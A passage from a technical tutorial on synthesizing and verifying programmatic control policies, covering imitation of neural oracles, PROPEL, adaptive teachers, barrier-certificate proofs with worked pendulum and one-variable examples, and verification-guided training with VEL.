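where d is the number of variables. Halving the disagreement therefore doubles the number of rules for two variables, but multiplies it by 8 for four and by 32 for six. An affine guard represents the same boundary exactly with d + 1 numbers. How much size an engineer must pay for extra fidelity thus depends heavily on the sketch.

### The closest program may not be the best of its size

Imitating the clipped oracle, −5x limited to between −1 and 1, can exaggerate how much performance a simpler program must give up. Suppose the action sets the rate of change of x, the motor clips every command to between −1 and 1, and the cost of a run is the integral of x² over time. From x = 1, the oracle moves at full speed until x = 0.2, which adds (1 − 0.2³)/3, or about 0.331, to the cost. The slower final approach adds 0.004. The table gives the cost of the closest imitations, fitted by least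 squares with x spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Template | Parameters | Root-mean-square error | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 2 | 0.37 | 15% |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.21 | 9% |
| Two affine branches | 6 | 0.18 | 3% |
| Three affine branches | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The affine program −5x avoids the entire 15% loss without eight more parameters, because the motor clips the program's commands to exactly the oracle's actions. Least squares doesn't select this program because its error before clipping is 2.07, more than five times that of the closest affine program.

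Here the engineer could fix the problem by clipping the commands before comparing them. Having too few guards is harder to fix. Suppose the oracle reaches its goal by a short route with ten turns, and a longer route has only one turn. A program with one guard can turn only once, so if it imitates the oracle, it follows the short route as far as the second turn and drives into a wall. A program that takes the longer route differs from the oracle from the first junction onward but reaches the goal. With ten guards, imitating the oracle would be the better choice.

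In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer searched directly for the decision tree of a limited size with the highest expected return. They expressed the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Imitation produced worse trees, which they attribute to oracle policies too complex for a small tree to represent. Their optimal trees of depth three often came close to the best possible return. The method needs a complete model of the task, which limits its use for torques and steering angles, but on a small task it can separate the loss due to a program's size from the loss due to imitation.

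### PROPEL: improving the oracle in small steps

PROPEL avoids the problem by never asking a program to imitate a network that has moved far away from it. It works as follows:

1. Start with a program π, such as a hand-written PID controller.
2. Add a network f to it, so that the action is π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number. Train f by reinforcement learning while π stays fixed.
3. Use this combined controller as the oracle, and synthesize a program that imitates it, with DAgger supplying the states.
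4. Make the result the new π, and go back to step 2.

The network supplies the gradient that a program with guards lacks. Step 3, called *projection*, then finds a program close to the improved controller. This is the same imitation task as before, but the oracle differs from an existing program only by a small correction. The new program may lose part of the improvement, and the next round can build on the rest.

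Verma and colleagues prove a bound on the result. Averaged over T rounds, the programs' expected cost exceeds that of the best program in the language by at most a constant times

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

Here ε is the projection error, σ measures the noise in the estimated gradient, and β is the gradient's systematic error. Projection errors don't add up over successive rounds, but they do limit progress. If ε is 0.01, the square root is about 0.14 after 100 rounds and can never fall below 0.1, so more accurate imitation soon becomes more useful than further rounds.

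The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which means that a controller that averages the actions of two others has a cost no higher than the average of theirs. An obstacle in the road can violate this assumption, because steering left or right around it is safe but the average of the two commands drives the car straight into it. The bound therefore doesn't apply to most driving tasks, and the case for PROPEL on those tasks depends on experiments.

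The main experiment used five racing tracks and 25 training runs per method. Each entry gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed. A dash means more than half the runs crashed.

| Controller | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written PID | 313, 0% | 323, 0% | 244, 0% | 340, 0% | 403, 0% |
| Network | 79, 24% | 90, 28% | 101, 40% | –, 68% | –, 92% |
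| Program imitating the network | 108, 24% | 127, 28% | 163, 40% | –, 68% | –, 92% |
| Tree imitating the network | 84, 24% | 88, 28% | 111, 40% | –, 68% | –, 92% |
| PROPEL program | 94, 4% | 119, 4% | 147, 12% | 125, 16% | 257, 16% |
| PROPEL tree | 78, 4% | 79, 4% | 110, 16% | 119, 24% | 236, 36% |

The programs and trees that imitated a fixed network had the same crash rates as the network on every track. PROPEL crashed much less often than plain imitation, and both forms of it were faster on every track. The hand-written controller never crashed, so it would be the best choice if even a 4% crash rate were unacceptable, but it took between 1.6 and 3.3 times as long per lap as the PROPEL program.

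Much of the improvement on the hardest tracks came from starting with this safe controller. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from the trained networks instead, crash rates were still 68% on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2. On the other three tracks, the resulting programs were 10% to 15% faster than plain imitations of the same kind of network. They crashed less often on G-Track and E-Road, but more often on Aalborg (48% against 40%). Alternating between training and projection helped somewhat on its own, but it didn't make up for a poor initial controller.

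Two smaller tasks show more clearly how much performance plain imitation can lose. On a continuous version of MountainCar, the network scored 97.2, a program that imitated it 67.0, and the PROPEL program 95.6. On a pendulum swing-up task, the scores were −132.7, −435.7 and −187.7. The PROPEL programs closed 95% of the gap between the network and the imitating program on the first task and 82% on the second. They came from languages similar to those of the imitating programs, so most of the gap was not an inevitable result of using a program.

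### A teacher that adapts to the program

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) developed a different remedy in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, while building the parking program mentioned earlier. That program is a *state machine*, which has a formula for the action in each mode and conditions for switching between modes. State machines are hard to optimize directly.

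The teacher in this method is not a network. For each of several starting positions, an optimizer uses the equations of motion to plan a fixed sequence of simple actions and their durations. It chooses the plan τ that maximizes

λR(τ) + log p(τ | π)

where R(τ) is the plan's reward, p(τ | π) is the probability that the current program π would produce this plan, and λ sets the balance between them. (During training, the program's numbers have some random variation, which is why a plan has a probability.) Of two plans that work equally well, the optimizer therefore picks the one that the program can reproduce more easily.

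The algorithm then estimates which mode each segment of a plan belongs to, and fits the program's action formulas and switching conditions to the segments assigned to them. The planner runs again with the updated program, and the two steps alternate.

In one example with two starting positions, the teacher's plans had the maximum reward of 0 in both rounds. The program's rewards were −0.30 and −0.36 after the first round and −0.15 and −0.04 after the second. The teacher had adapted to the program by finding plans that were just as good but easier to imitate.

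Inala and colleagues tested the method on six control tasks, under conditions outside the training range, such as tighter parking spaces and longer obstacle courses. No task needed more than four modes. On four tasks, the programs succeeded in every test run. On the other two, a simulated quadcopter sometimes collided late in the course. Neural policies mostly did well in training but failed in the new conditions on all but two tasks. Optimizing the same kind of state machine without a teacher worked poorly even in training.

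The results are for the best of five training runs, and the teacher had access to the equations of motion, which the neural policies did not. None of the baselines uses a fixed teacher, so the experiments can't show how much of the success came from adapting the teacher to the program. A neural oracle could be adapted in the same way, by adding a penalty during training for moving away from the current program. Adaptation is most useful when several strategies earn nearly the same return and only some of them fit the sketch.

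The finished parking program is also easy to modify because it is small. Inala and colleagues set the steering angle to its maximum and reduced the distance that the car keeps from its neighbors, editing one or two numbers by hand for each change. There is no comparably simple way to make such changes to a network.

### Choosing the size

Verma and colleagues' rule for near-ties in lap time, which favors the program with fewer conditionals, can be extended to any measure of size:

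1. Before fitting anything, choose the measure of size and the largest acceptable loss of return, along with any limits on crashes or proof time. An engineer who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can justify almost any program.
2. Arrange the sketches in a ladder in which each one contains the one before. An example is a linear formula, an affine formula, two affine branches and three. Polynomials of increasing degree form a separate ladder.
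3. Fit each sketch from several random seeds, and start one of these fits from the best program on the previous rung. The best program in a larger sketch can't be worse than the best in a smaller one, so if the measured return falls clearly, the search has failed.
4. Improve each program by searching on the return, or with a few rounds of PROPEL. Without this step, the ladder mixes the cost of simplicity with the cost of imitation, as in the clipped-oracle table.
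5. Run all the programs from the same new set of initial states, and attempt the same proof for each one. Plot the return and the proof time against size.
6. Take the smallest program that meets every limit.

The tolerance has to be larger than the measurement noise. If the difference in return between two programs has a standard deviation of 5 across initial states, its average over 100 initial states has a standard error of 0.5, which is small enough to detect a loss of 1 or more but not a loss of 0.2. Using the same initial states for every program usually reduces the standard deviation, because a difficult start affects them all.

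What to plot depends on the program's purpose. If the program replaces the network, it has to meet the limit on return by itself. If it shields the network, it should be judged by the return of the two together, the number of interventions and the time taken to evaluate the guards. If it explains the network, the engineer should plot fidelity on the states the network visits and skip step 4, which would improve the program by making it less like the network.

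## Checking the program, with a worked example

A fitted program needs three checks, starting with the quickest. The engineer compares the program's actions with the oracle's on new runs, then measures how the machine performs under the program's control, and finally looks for an inductive invariant. If a program crashes in simulation from a permitted initial state, no invariant exists, so running a solver on it wastes time.

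Each check should use the program exactly as it will run, with its printed coefficients, the real control interval, the motor's limits and realistic sensor noise. Rounding alone can make a machine unstable. If it is stable only with a gain below −1.5, then −1.504 works but −1.50 doesn't.

### New runs and their limits

The first check, described earlier, is to run the program from new initial states and query the oracle at the states it visits. Holding back some states from the training runs isn't enough, because states recorded 0.01 seconds apart are nearly identical. No fixed error level separates good programs from bad ones. The check is mainly useful for showing where the program and the oracle disagree, which helps explain any failure in the later checks.

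The second check measures the program's return and counts its failures. Running the oracle from the same initial states shows which faults the program inherited. If both controllers fail from the same start, closer imitation won't help. If only the program fails, the engineer can look for the first point where the two runs diverge.

Test runs without a failure provide little evidence about rare failures. If a program fails in none of n independent runs, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of three per thousand, and it would take about three million such runs to show a rate below one in a million. This bound applies only to runs of the tested length, from initial states drawn in the same way.

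### The barrier conditions, applied to the pendulum

The third check covers every initial state and all future time. It requires a function E of the state, known as a *barrier certificate*, that meets the three conditions given earlier:

1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the closed loop goes from s to s′ in one step.

No step can raise E, so the states with E ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) credits Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) with the theorem that such a function implies safety.

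The published pendulum program, −12.05η − 5.87ω, is simple enough to check by hand once the machine has definite constants. *Finding Control Invariant Sets via Lipschitz Constants of Linear Programs* (2024) gives the equation for a frictionless inverted pendulum, which in the notation used here is

mℓ²η̈ = mgℓ sin η + a

where m is the mass, ℓ the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For illustration, take the constants in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, with g = 9.81. The benchmark of Zhu and colleagues may have used others. With the program in control, the angular acceleration is

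ω̇ = 9.81 sin η − 12.05η − 5.87ω

In radians, the limits of ±20° for the initial states and ±90° for the safe ones are ±0.349 and ±1.571. This quadratic function meets all three conditions:

E(η, ω) = 5η² + ηω + ω² − 1

- Unsafe states: for a given ω, the smallest possible value of E is 0.95ω² − 1, which is at least 1.34 when ω is outside ±90°. For a given η, the smallest value is 4.75η² − 1, which is at least 10.7 when η is outside ±90°. Both are positive.
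- Initial states: E is largest where η and ω are both 20° or both −20°. There it equals 7 × 0.349² − 1, or about −0.15.
- Steps: let k = 12.05 − 9.81 (sin η)/η, so that ω̇ = −kη − 5.87ω. One Euler step of 0.01 seconds changes E by

0.01 · [ −(k − 0.01k²)η² + (4.13 − 1.893k)ηω − 10.40ω² ]

The bracket is negative in every state except the origin as long as k lies between about 0.31 and 14.0. The value of k rises from 2.24 when the rod is upright to 12.05 at 180°, so every step lowers E, whatever the rod's position.

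The set where E ≤ 0 extends to an angle of about 26°, so the proof gives a much tighter limit than the required 90°. Without the term ηω, condition 3 fails whenever the rod is momentarily at rest away from upright, because an Euler step then adds velocity without changing the angle, and 5η² + ω² increases.

A solver finds these coefficients if the template contains a suitable function. A quadratic was enough here, but not for Zhu and colleagues' three-formula pendulum program.

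### What the proof leaves open

The proof is about the equations, which the machine may not follow exactly. In the pendulum example, the program pulls the rod toward upright with a strength of 12.05/m, while gravity pulls it away with a strength of 9.81. The program can therefore hold the rod upright only if the mass m is below about 1.23 kg. With a mass of 1.3 kg, the rod comes to rest leaning at about 33°. This is within the 90° safety limit, but the program no longer balances the rod upright. The original proof doesn't cover this case either, because the rod leaves the 26° region. Zhu and colleagues handled changes to the pendulum's mass or length by synthesizing a new program for the changed machine, without retraining the network.

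The model should also include the motor's torque limits. Inside the invariant, the program can output a torque of up to about 7.2 N·m. The motor in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* can deliver 17.5 N·m, so the proof holds without clipping the program's output. If the motor couldn't deliver the torque the program outputs, the proof would have to use the program with its output clipped to the motor's limits.

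A further gap comes from treating time as a series of steps. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Euler's method can approximate the motion poorly when the equations are highly nonlinear. Even an exact step describes the state only when the controller reads the sensors. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that, in practice, engineers also have to consider safety between readings. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) says this is because the controller holds its action constant while the state keeps moving. The paper tightens the condition at each reading by a margin that covers the time until the next one.

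Movement between readings is a minor concern for the pendulum. The angular velocity inside the invariant is at most about 1.03 radians per second, so the rod turns by at most about 0.6° in 0.01 seconds, and the unsafe region is more than 60° away. This doesn't remove the error in the Euler step, which a complete proof would include as a bounded disturbance.

The proof covers only the program, so a network in control needs the program as a fallback. But the network can also be proved safe within the invariant if the program's closed loop tolerates any action error up to some size, and the network's actions differ from the program's by less than that at every state in the invariant. Checking sampled states can't prove this bound, but a network verifier can, without following the loop through time.

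### A machine with one variable

The following machine is an invented illustration, small enough to check every number by hand. Its state x changes at the rate

ẋ = 1.5x + u

where u is the action. Without control, x grows about 4.5-fold per second. The initial states are |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 1. The oracle is u = −2x + x³, which gives the closed loop ẋ = −0.5x + x³. This loop returns to zero from any start with |x| below √0.5, or about 0.707, and runs away from any start beyond it. The oracle is therefore safe from the initial states, although it would fail from 0.8.

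The sketch is u = θx. The closed loop is then ẋ = (1.5 + θ)x, which is stable only if θ is below −1.5.

If the recorded states are spread evenly between −L and L, least squares gives

θ = −2 + (average of x⁴)/(average of x²) = −2 + 0.6L²

Fitting to states in [−1, 1] gives θ = −1.4, which is unstable, while fitting to states in [−0.5, 0.5] gives θ = −1.85, which is stable. The oracle's cubic term weakens its correction at large |x|, so including distant states weakens the fitted gain everywhere. For states in [−L, L], the fitted program becomes unstable once L exceeds about 0.91.

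Measuring the error on the wide range makes the wrong program look better, because that range includes states that a working program would not visit. On [−1, 1], the mean squared error is 0.023 for −1.4x and 0.090 for −1.85x, about four times as large. On [−0.5, 0.5], where the machine starts, it is 0.017 for −1.4x and 0.00036 for −1.85x.

A short simulation could also miss the problem. Under −1.4x, a run starting from 0.5 reaches only 0.82 after five seconds and becomes unsafe after 6.9 seconds, so a five-second test records no failure. A plot of |x| against time would show the problem much earlier, because the curve never turns back toward zero.

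### One step of random search

Suppose the engineer scores each θ on the program's own run from 0.5, continued forever, by integrating the squared difference between its action and the oracle's over time. With c = θ + 2, the total error for a stable program is

J = (c²/8 − c/32 + 1/384) / (0.5 − c)

Setting the slope to zero gives c² − c + 5/48 = 0. The solution in the stable range is c ≈ 0.118, so the best θ is about −1.88.

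This differs slightly from the least-squares value of −1.85 for two reasons. A decaying run is near zero much of the time, where the oracle's gain is −2, and this weighting alone would move the best θ to −1.875. The remaining difference of 0.007 arises because θ also affects the states, and a more negative θ brings them to zero sooner.

The random search described earlier approaches this value from the scores alone. Start at θ = −1.6 with ν = 0.05, a random direction of δ = 1 and a step size of 0.02:

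1. The first trial program, −1.55x, has a total error of 0.277, so its score is −0.277.
2. The second, −1.65x, has a total error of 0.047, so its score is −0.047.
3. The difference between the scores is −0.231. Dividing by ν gives −4.61, and multiplying by the step size and δ gives −0.092.
4. The new value of θ is −1.69.

This one step reduces the total error from 0.101 to 0.025. With δ = −1, the trial programs would swap places and θ would move by the same amount.

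The next step, with the same settings, moves θ by only 0.016 because the slope is much gentler there. Near the optimum, each update with δ = ±1 covers less than 3% of the remaining distance, so a search that stops when θ barely changes could stop far too early. Starting at the least-squares value of −1.85 avoids most of these updates.

The search would also have trouble if it started too close to −1.5. From −1.54, one trial program would be −1.49x, which is unstable and has an infinite total error. Real searches use rollouts of finite length, so the score would be finite, but it could still be large enough to move θ far past the optimum.

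### Proving −1.85x safe

For −1.85x, take E = x² − 0.25. It is at least 0.75 in the unsafe states and at most zero in the initial states. In continuous time, the third condition requires that E never increase along a run. Its rate of change is

2xẋ = 2x · (−0.35x) = −0.7x²

which is never positive, so the program is safe for all time.

The function x² − r² is a valid certificate for any r with 0.5 ≤ r < 1, and a larger r allows for larger disturbances. If a disturbance d changes the dynamics to ẋ = −0.35x + d, a state that starts in the set |x| ≤ r stays there as long as |d| is at most 0.35r. This bound is 0.175 for r = 0.5 and nearly twice that for r close to 1.

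The same margin extends the proof to the oracle. On |x| ≤ 0.5, the oracle's action differs from −1.85x by at most 0.05, which is within the tolerance of 0.175, so the oracle is safe from every initial state. At |x| = 0.8, the difference is 0.39, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.28, so the argument fails. It should fail there, because the state diverges when the oracle controls the system from 0.8.

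This machine also shows how a proof about Euler steps can go wrong. With a control interval of t seconds, an Euler step multiplies x by 1 − 0.35t, so condition 3 holds for any interval up to about 5.7 seconds. But if the controller really holds its action constant for t seconds, the machine multiplies x by

1.233 − 0.233e^(1.5t)

This factor stays between −1 and 1 only for intervals up to about 1.5 seconds. At an interval of two seconds, the Euler model reduces x from 0.5 to 0.15, but in the actual machine x goes to about −1.7, far into the unsafe region. At 0.01 seconds, the two factors differ by less than 0.00003.

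### Richer sketches for the same machine

With θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 1, the cubic sketch θ₁x + θ₂x³ copies the oracle exactly, so it passes every test that compares their actions. But it also copies the oracle's divergence beyond 0.707. Starting from x = 0.8, both controllers drive the state into the unsafe region in 0.8 seconds, while the less faithful program −1.85x returns it to zero.

Another option is to add a guard at |x| = 0.5 and fit a linear formula on each side, using states spread evenly over [−1, 1]. This gives gains of −1.85 inside the guard and −1.34 outside it. The mean squared error is 0.013, about a seventh of the error for −1.85x alone. But the outer gain is above −1.5, so the state diverges whenever it starts with |x| > 0.5.

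| Program | Mean squared error on [−1, 1] | Mean squared error on [−0.5, 0.5] | Run from 0.5 | Run from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4x | 0.023 | 0.017 | Unsafe after 6.9 s | Unsafe after 2.2 s |
| −1.85x | 0.090 | 0.0004 | Returns to 0 | Returns to 0 |
| −2x + x³ | 0 | 0 | Returns to 0 | Unsafe after 0.8 s |
| Guarded: −1.85x inside, −1.34x outside | 0.013 | 0.0004 | Returns to 0 | Unsafe after 1.4 s |

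Of the four programs, −1.85x has the largest error on [−1, 1] and is the only one that recovers from 0.8.

The guarded program is safe from the stated initial states, but only by a small margin. Its only invariant of the form |x| ≤ r that contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones has r = 0.5. If a sudden push takes x from 0.49 to 0.51, x slowly diverges and becomes unsafe about four seconds later. A sensor error can have a similar effect by making the program select the outer formula too early. The oracle would have recovered from 0.51, so this fault comes from the fit. Squared error penalizes an action that is slightly too weak as much as one that is slightly too strong, although only the weak one lets x grow. Requiring both gains to be below −1.5 would fix this fault.

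### When a correct program has no polynomial certificate

The cubic program is safe from every initial state, but no polynomial E can prove this under the three conditions as written. From any x above 0.707, the closed loop drives x to infinity, and condition 3 means E can't increase along the way. A polynomial that never increases as x goes to infinity is either constant or falls without limit. E can't be constant, because it must be positive in some states and not in others. If E falls without limit, it becomes negative in the unsafe region, which violates condition 1.

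A function that isn't a polynomial does work. Cap x² at 0.5 and subtract 0.25:

E(x) = min(x², 0.5) − 0.25

When the state is within 0.707 of zero, it moves toward zero and E falls. Beyond that, E is constant at 0.25. This agrees with a result cited in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier certificate. So if the search finds no certificate for a safe system, the problem is in the template or the solver.

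Relaxing condition 3 is simpler than changing the template. The proof only requires that E not increase from states where E ≤ 0, since a run that starts in that set never leaves it. With this change, x² − 0.25 works for the cubic program too, because its rate of change, −x²(1 − 2x²), is never positive for |x| ≤ 0.5. However, the region where the condition applies now depends on the unknown coefficients of E, which makes the solver's problem harder.

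### From a failed check to its cause

A failed search for an invariant doesn't prove the program unsafe, so the engineer should first look for an actual failure. They can run the program from the states where the solver comes closest to violating a condition, with disturbances at their limits. If a run reaches an unsafe state, the program needs to change. If none does, the template is the more likely cause of the failed search.

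| Failed check | Likely cause | How to confirm it | Example from the one-variable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is large even on the fitted states | Sketch | Solve the fit exactly, then add a term or guard | On [−1, 1] the best linear formula leaves an error of 0.023, and a cubic term removes it |
| The error is small on the fitted states, but the program fails in its own runs | States | Refit on the states that the program visits | Narrowing the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] changes θ from −1.4 to −1.85 |
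| The error is small on the program's own states, but the machine performs badly | Objective | Check whether the remaining errors all push the machine in a harmful direction | The guarded program's action is slightly too weak just beyond 0.5 |
| Different seeds or starting values give different scores | Optimizer | Compare with an exact fit, or continue with a different step size | The search slows down at −1.69, far short of −1.88 |
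| No run fails, but the solver finds no invariant | Invariant template | Raise the degree, or require condition 3 only where E ≤ 0 | The cubic program has no polynomial certificate under the strict conditions |
| The program and the oracle fail from the same start | Oracle | Run the oracle alone | Both the cubic program and the oracle diverge from 0.8 |

These causes can occur together. The program −1.4x fails because of its training states, but a sketch that allowed cubic terms would have hidden this fault, since the cubic fits the oracle perfectly on either range. It helps to change one thing at a time and repeat all three checks after each change.

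If the machine fails despite a valid proof, the equations, the disturbance limits or the time step must be wrong. Changing how closely the program imitates the neural policy does not directly fix that.

### Using the verifier's result in training

So far, the engineer has had to return to an earlier step when a proof fails. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) automates this by training on the verifier's output. Its tool, VEL, starts from a guarded program trained by reinforcement learning without an oracle, then adjusts its parameters until the proof succeeds.

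The method addresses a problem that appeared in their oscillator example. The program had to reach a small target within 120 steps while avoiding an obstacle. It succeeded in extensive simulations, but the verifier couldn't confirm that it always would, because the region that it computed for the reachable states kept expanding. Wang and Zhu suggest that a verification failure can have three causes:

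- The program really does reach an unsafe state or miss its target.
- The verifier's regions have become too large through accumulated approximation errors.
- The problem lies between two control steps, where ordinary training takes no samples.

Simulated runs can expose only the first of these, so adding failed runs to the training data may not help with the others. VEL instead measures how far the verifier's regions violate the specification. For a requirement such as x ≤ b, the loss of a region is the largest amount by which any state in it exceeds b, or zero if none does. The loss of a whole run is the largest of its losses on the safety requirement at each step and on the target requirement at the last step. If this loss is zero, the program is correct for the stated horizon.

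The verifier provides no derivatives with respect to the program's parameters, so VEL uses the random search described earlier. VEL verifies each trial program and uses this loss in place of the score.

Suppose every run of the one-variable machine from |x| ≤ 0.5 must end within |x| ≤ 0.4 after one second. With the program −1.4x, the region grows to |x| ≤ 0.553, so the loss is 0.153. One update with ν = 0.05, δ = 1 and a step size of 0.3 moves θ to −1.73. The region then shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.397, so the loss is zero. If the verifier overestimated the size of the final region by 5%, its bound would be 0.416, and the search would continue until θ was about −1.77. The program would then be more stable than it needs to be, which compensates for the verifier's imprecision.

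Neither value imitates the oracle as closely as −1.88 does, because VEL's loss contains no imitation term. An engineer who wants the program to stay close to the oracle could start from the imitating program and add the imitation error, with a small weight, to the verifier's loss.

VEL produced a verified program for each of its fourteen benchmarks. Seven passed at the first attempt. The other seven already performed satisfactorily in tests but needed the training loop because of approximation errors, and the whole process took 2 to 196 seconds for each. On the six benchmarks whose training curves Wang and Zhu show, the average loss over five random seeds fell to zero. They warn that the search could also settle at a nonzero loss, since the general verification problem is undecidable.

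The loop is feasible because verification is fast. Verifying the final program took less than 10 seconds on twelve of the fourteen benchmarks. On Tora, a cart attached to a wall by a spring, a verifier for neural controllers ran for more than 13,000 seconds and still produced regions too imprecise to use. Repeating that calculation at every update would be impractical. But on MountainCar, verifying the program took 233 seconds, while another tool verified a neural network in 52.

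The initial regions in these tests are small. The oscillator starts in a square only 0.02 wide, and the pendulum starts within ±0.1 radians (about ±6°), while Zhu and colleagues covered ±20°. Larger regions generally increase the approximation error, so these results don't show how well the loop would work on their original problem.

Wang and Zhu use soft guards, which blend the two branches, and VEL verifies the blended version. At the boundary point of the oscillator program where the action jumps from about −0.65 to 7.09, the blend gives the average, 3.22. An engineer who deploys the program with ordinary if-then guards is running a different controller and has to verify that one separately.

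Most of VEL's guarantees cover a fixed number of steps, but for three infinite-horizon tasks, the specification requires the machine to stay safe and return to a chosen region by the end of each episode, so the episodes can repeat forever. Wang and Zhu, in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, extend this idea to tasks with several stages, such as driving a car back and forth between two positions. They train and verify a controller for each stage, and show that the cycle always ends within the region where it began. This gives an inductive invariant for the whole cycle, though the verifier only has to analyze one stage at a time.

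*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) applies the same kind of loop to a controller that isn't a short program. A learner trains separate agents for different sets of initial conditions, and a verifier tests the combined controller on sampled behavior. The loop ends once the controller meets the specification with a chosen probability and confidence. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for every state, but it doesn't require an exact model.

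*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes two ways to train neural controllers for verification. One adds the verifier's counterexamples to the training data, as in CEGIS, but this alone often fails to produce a network that is easy to verify. The other, *certified training*, includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss. Those bounds are differentiable, so training can use their gradient, whereas VEL has to estimate a gradient from repeated verifications. A differentiable verifier could also provide gradients for a short program with smooth guards. With many parameters, this would require far fewer verifications per update than VEL.
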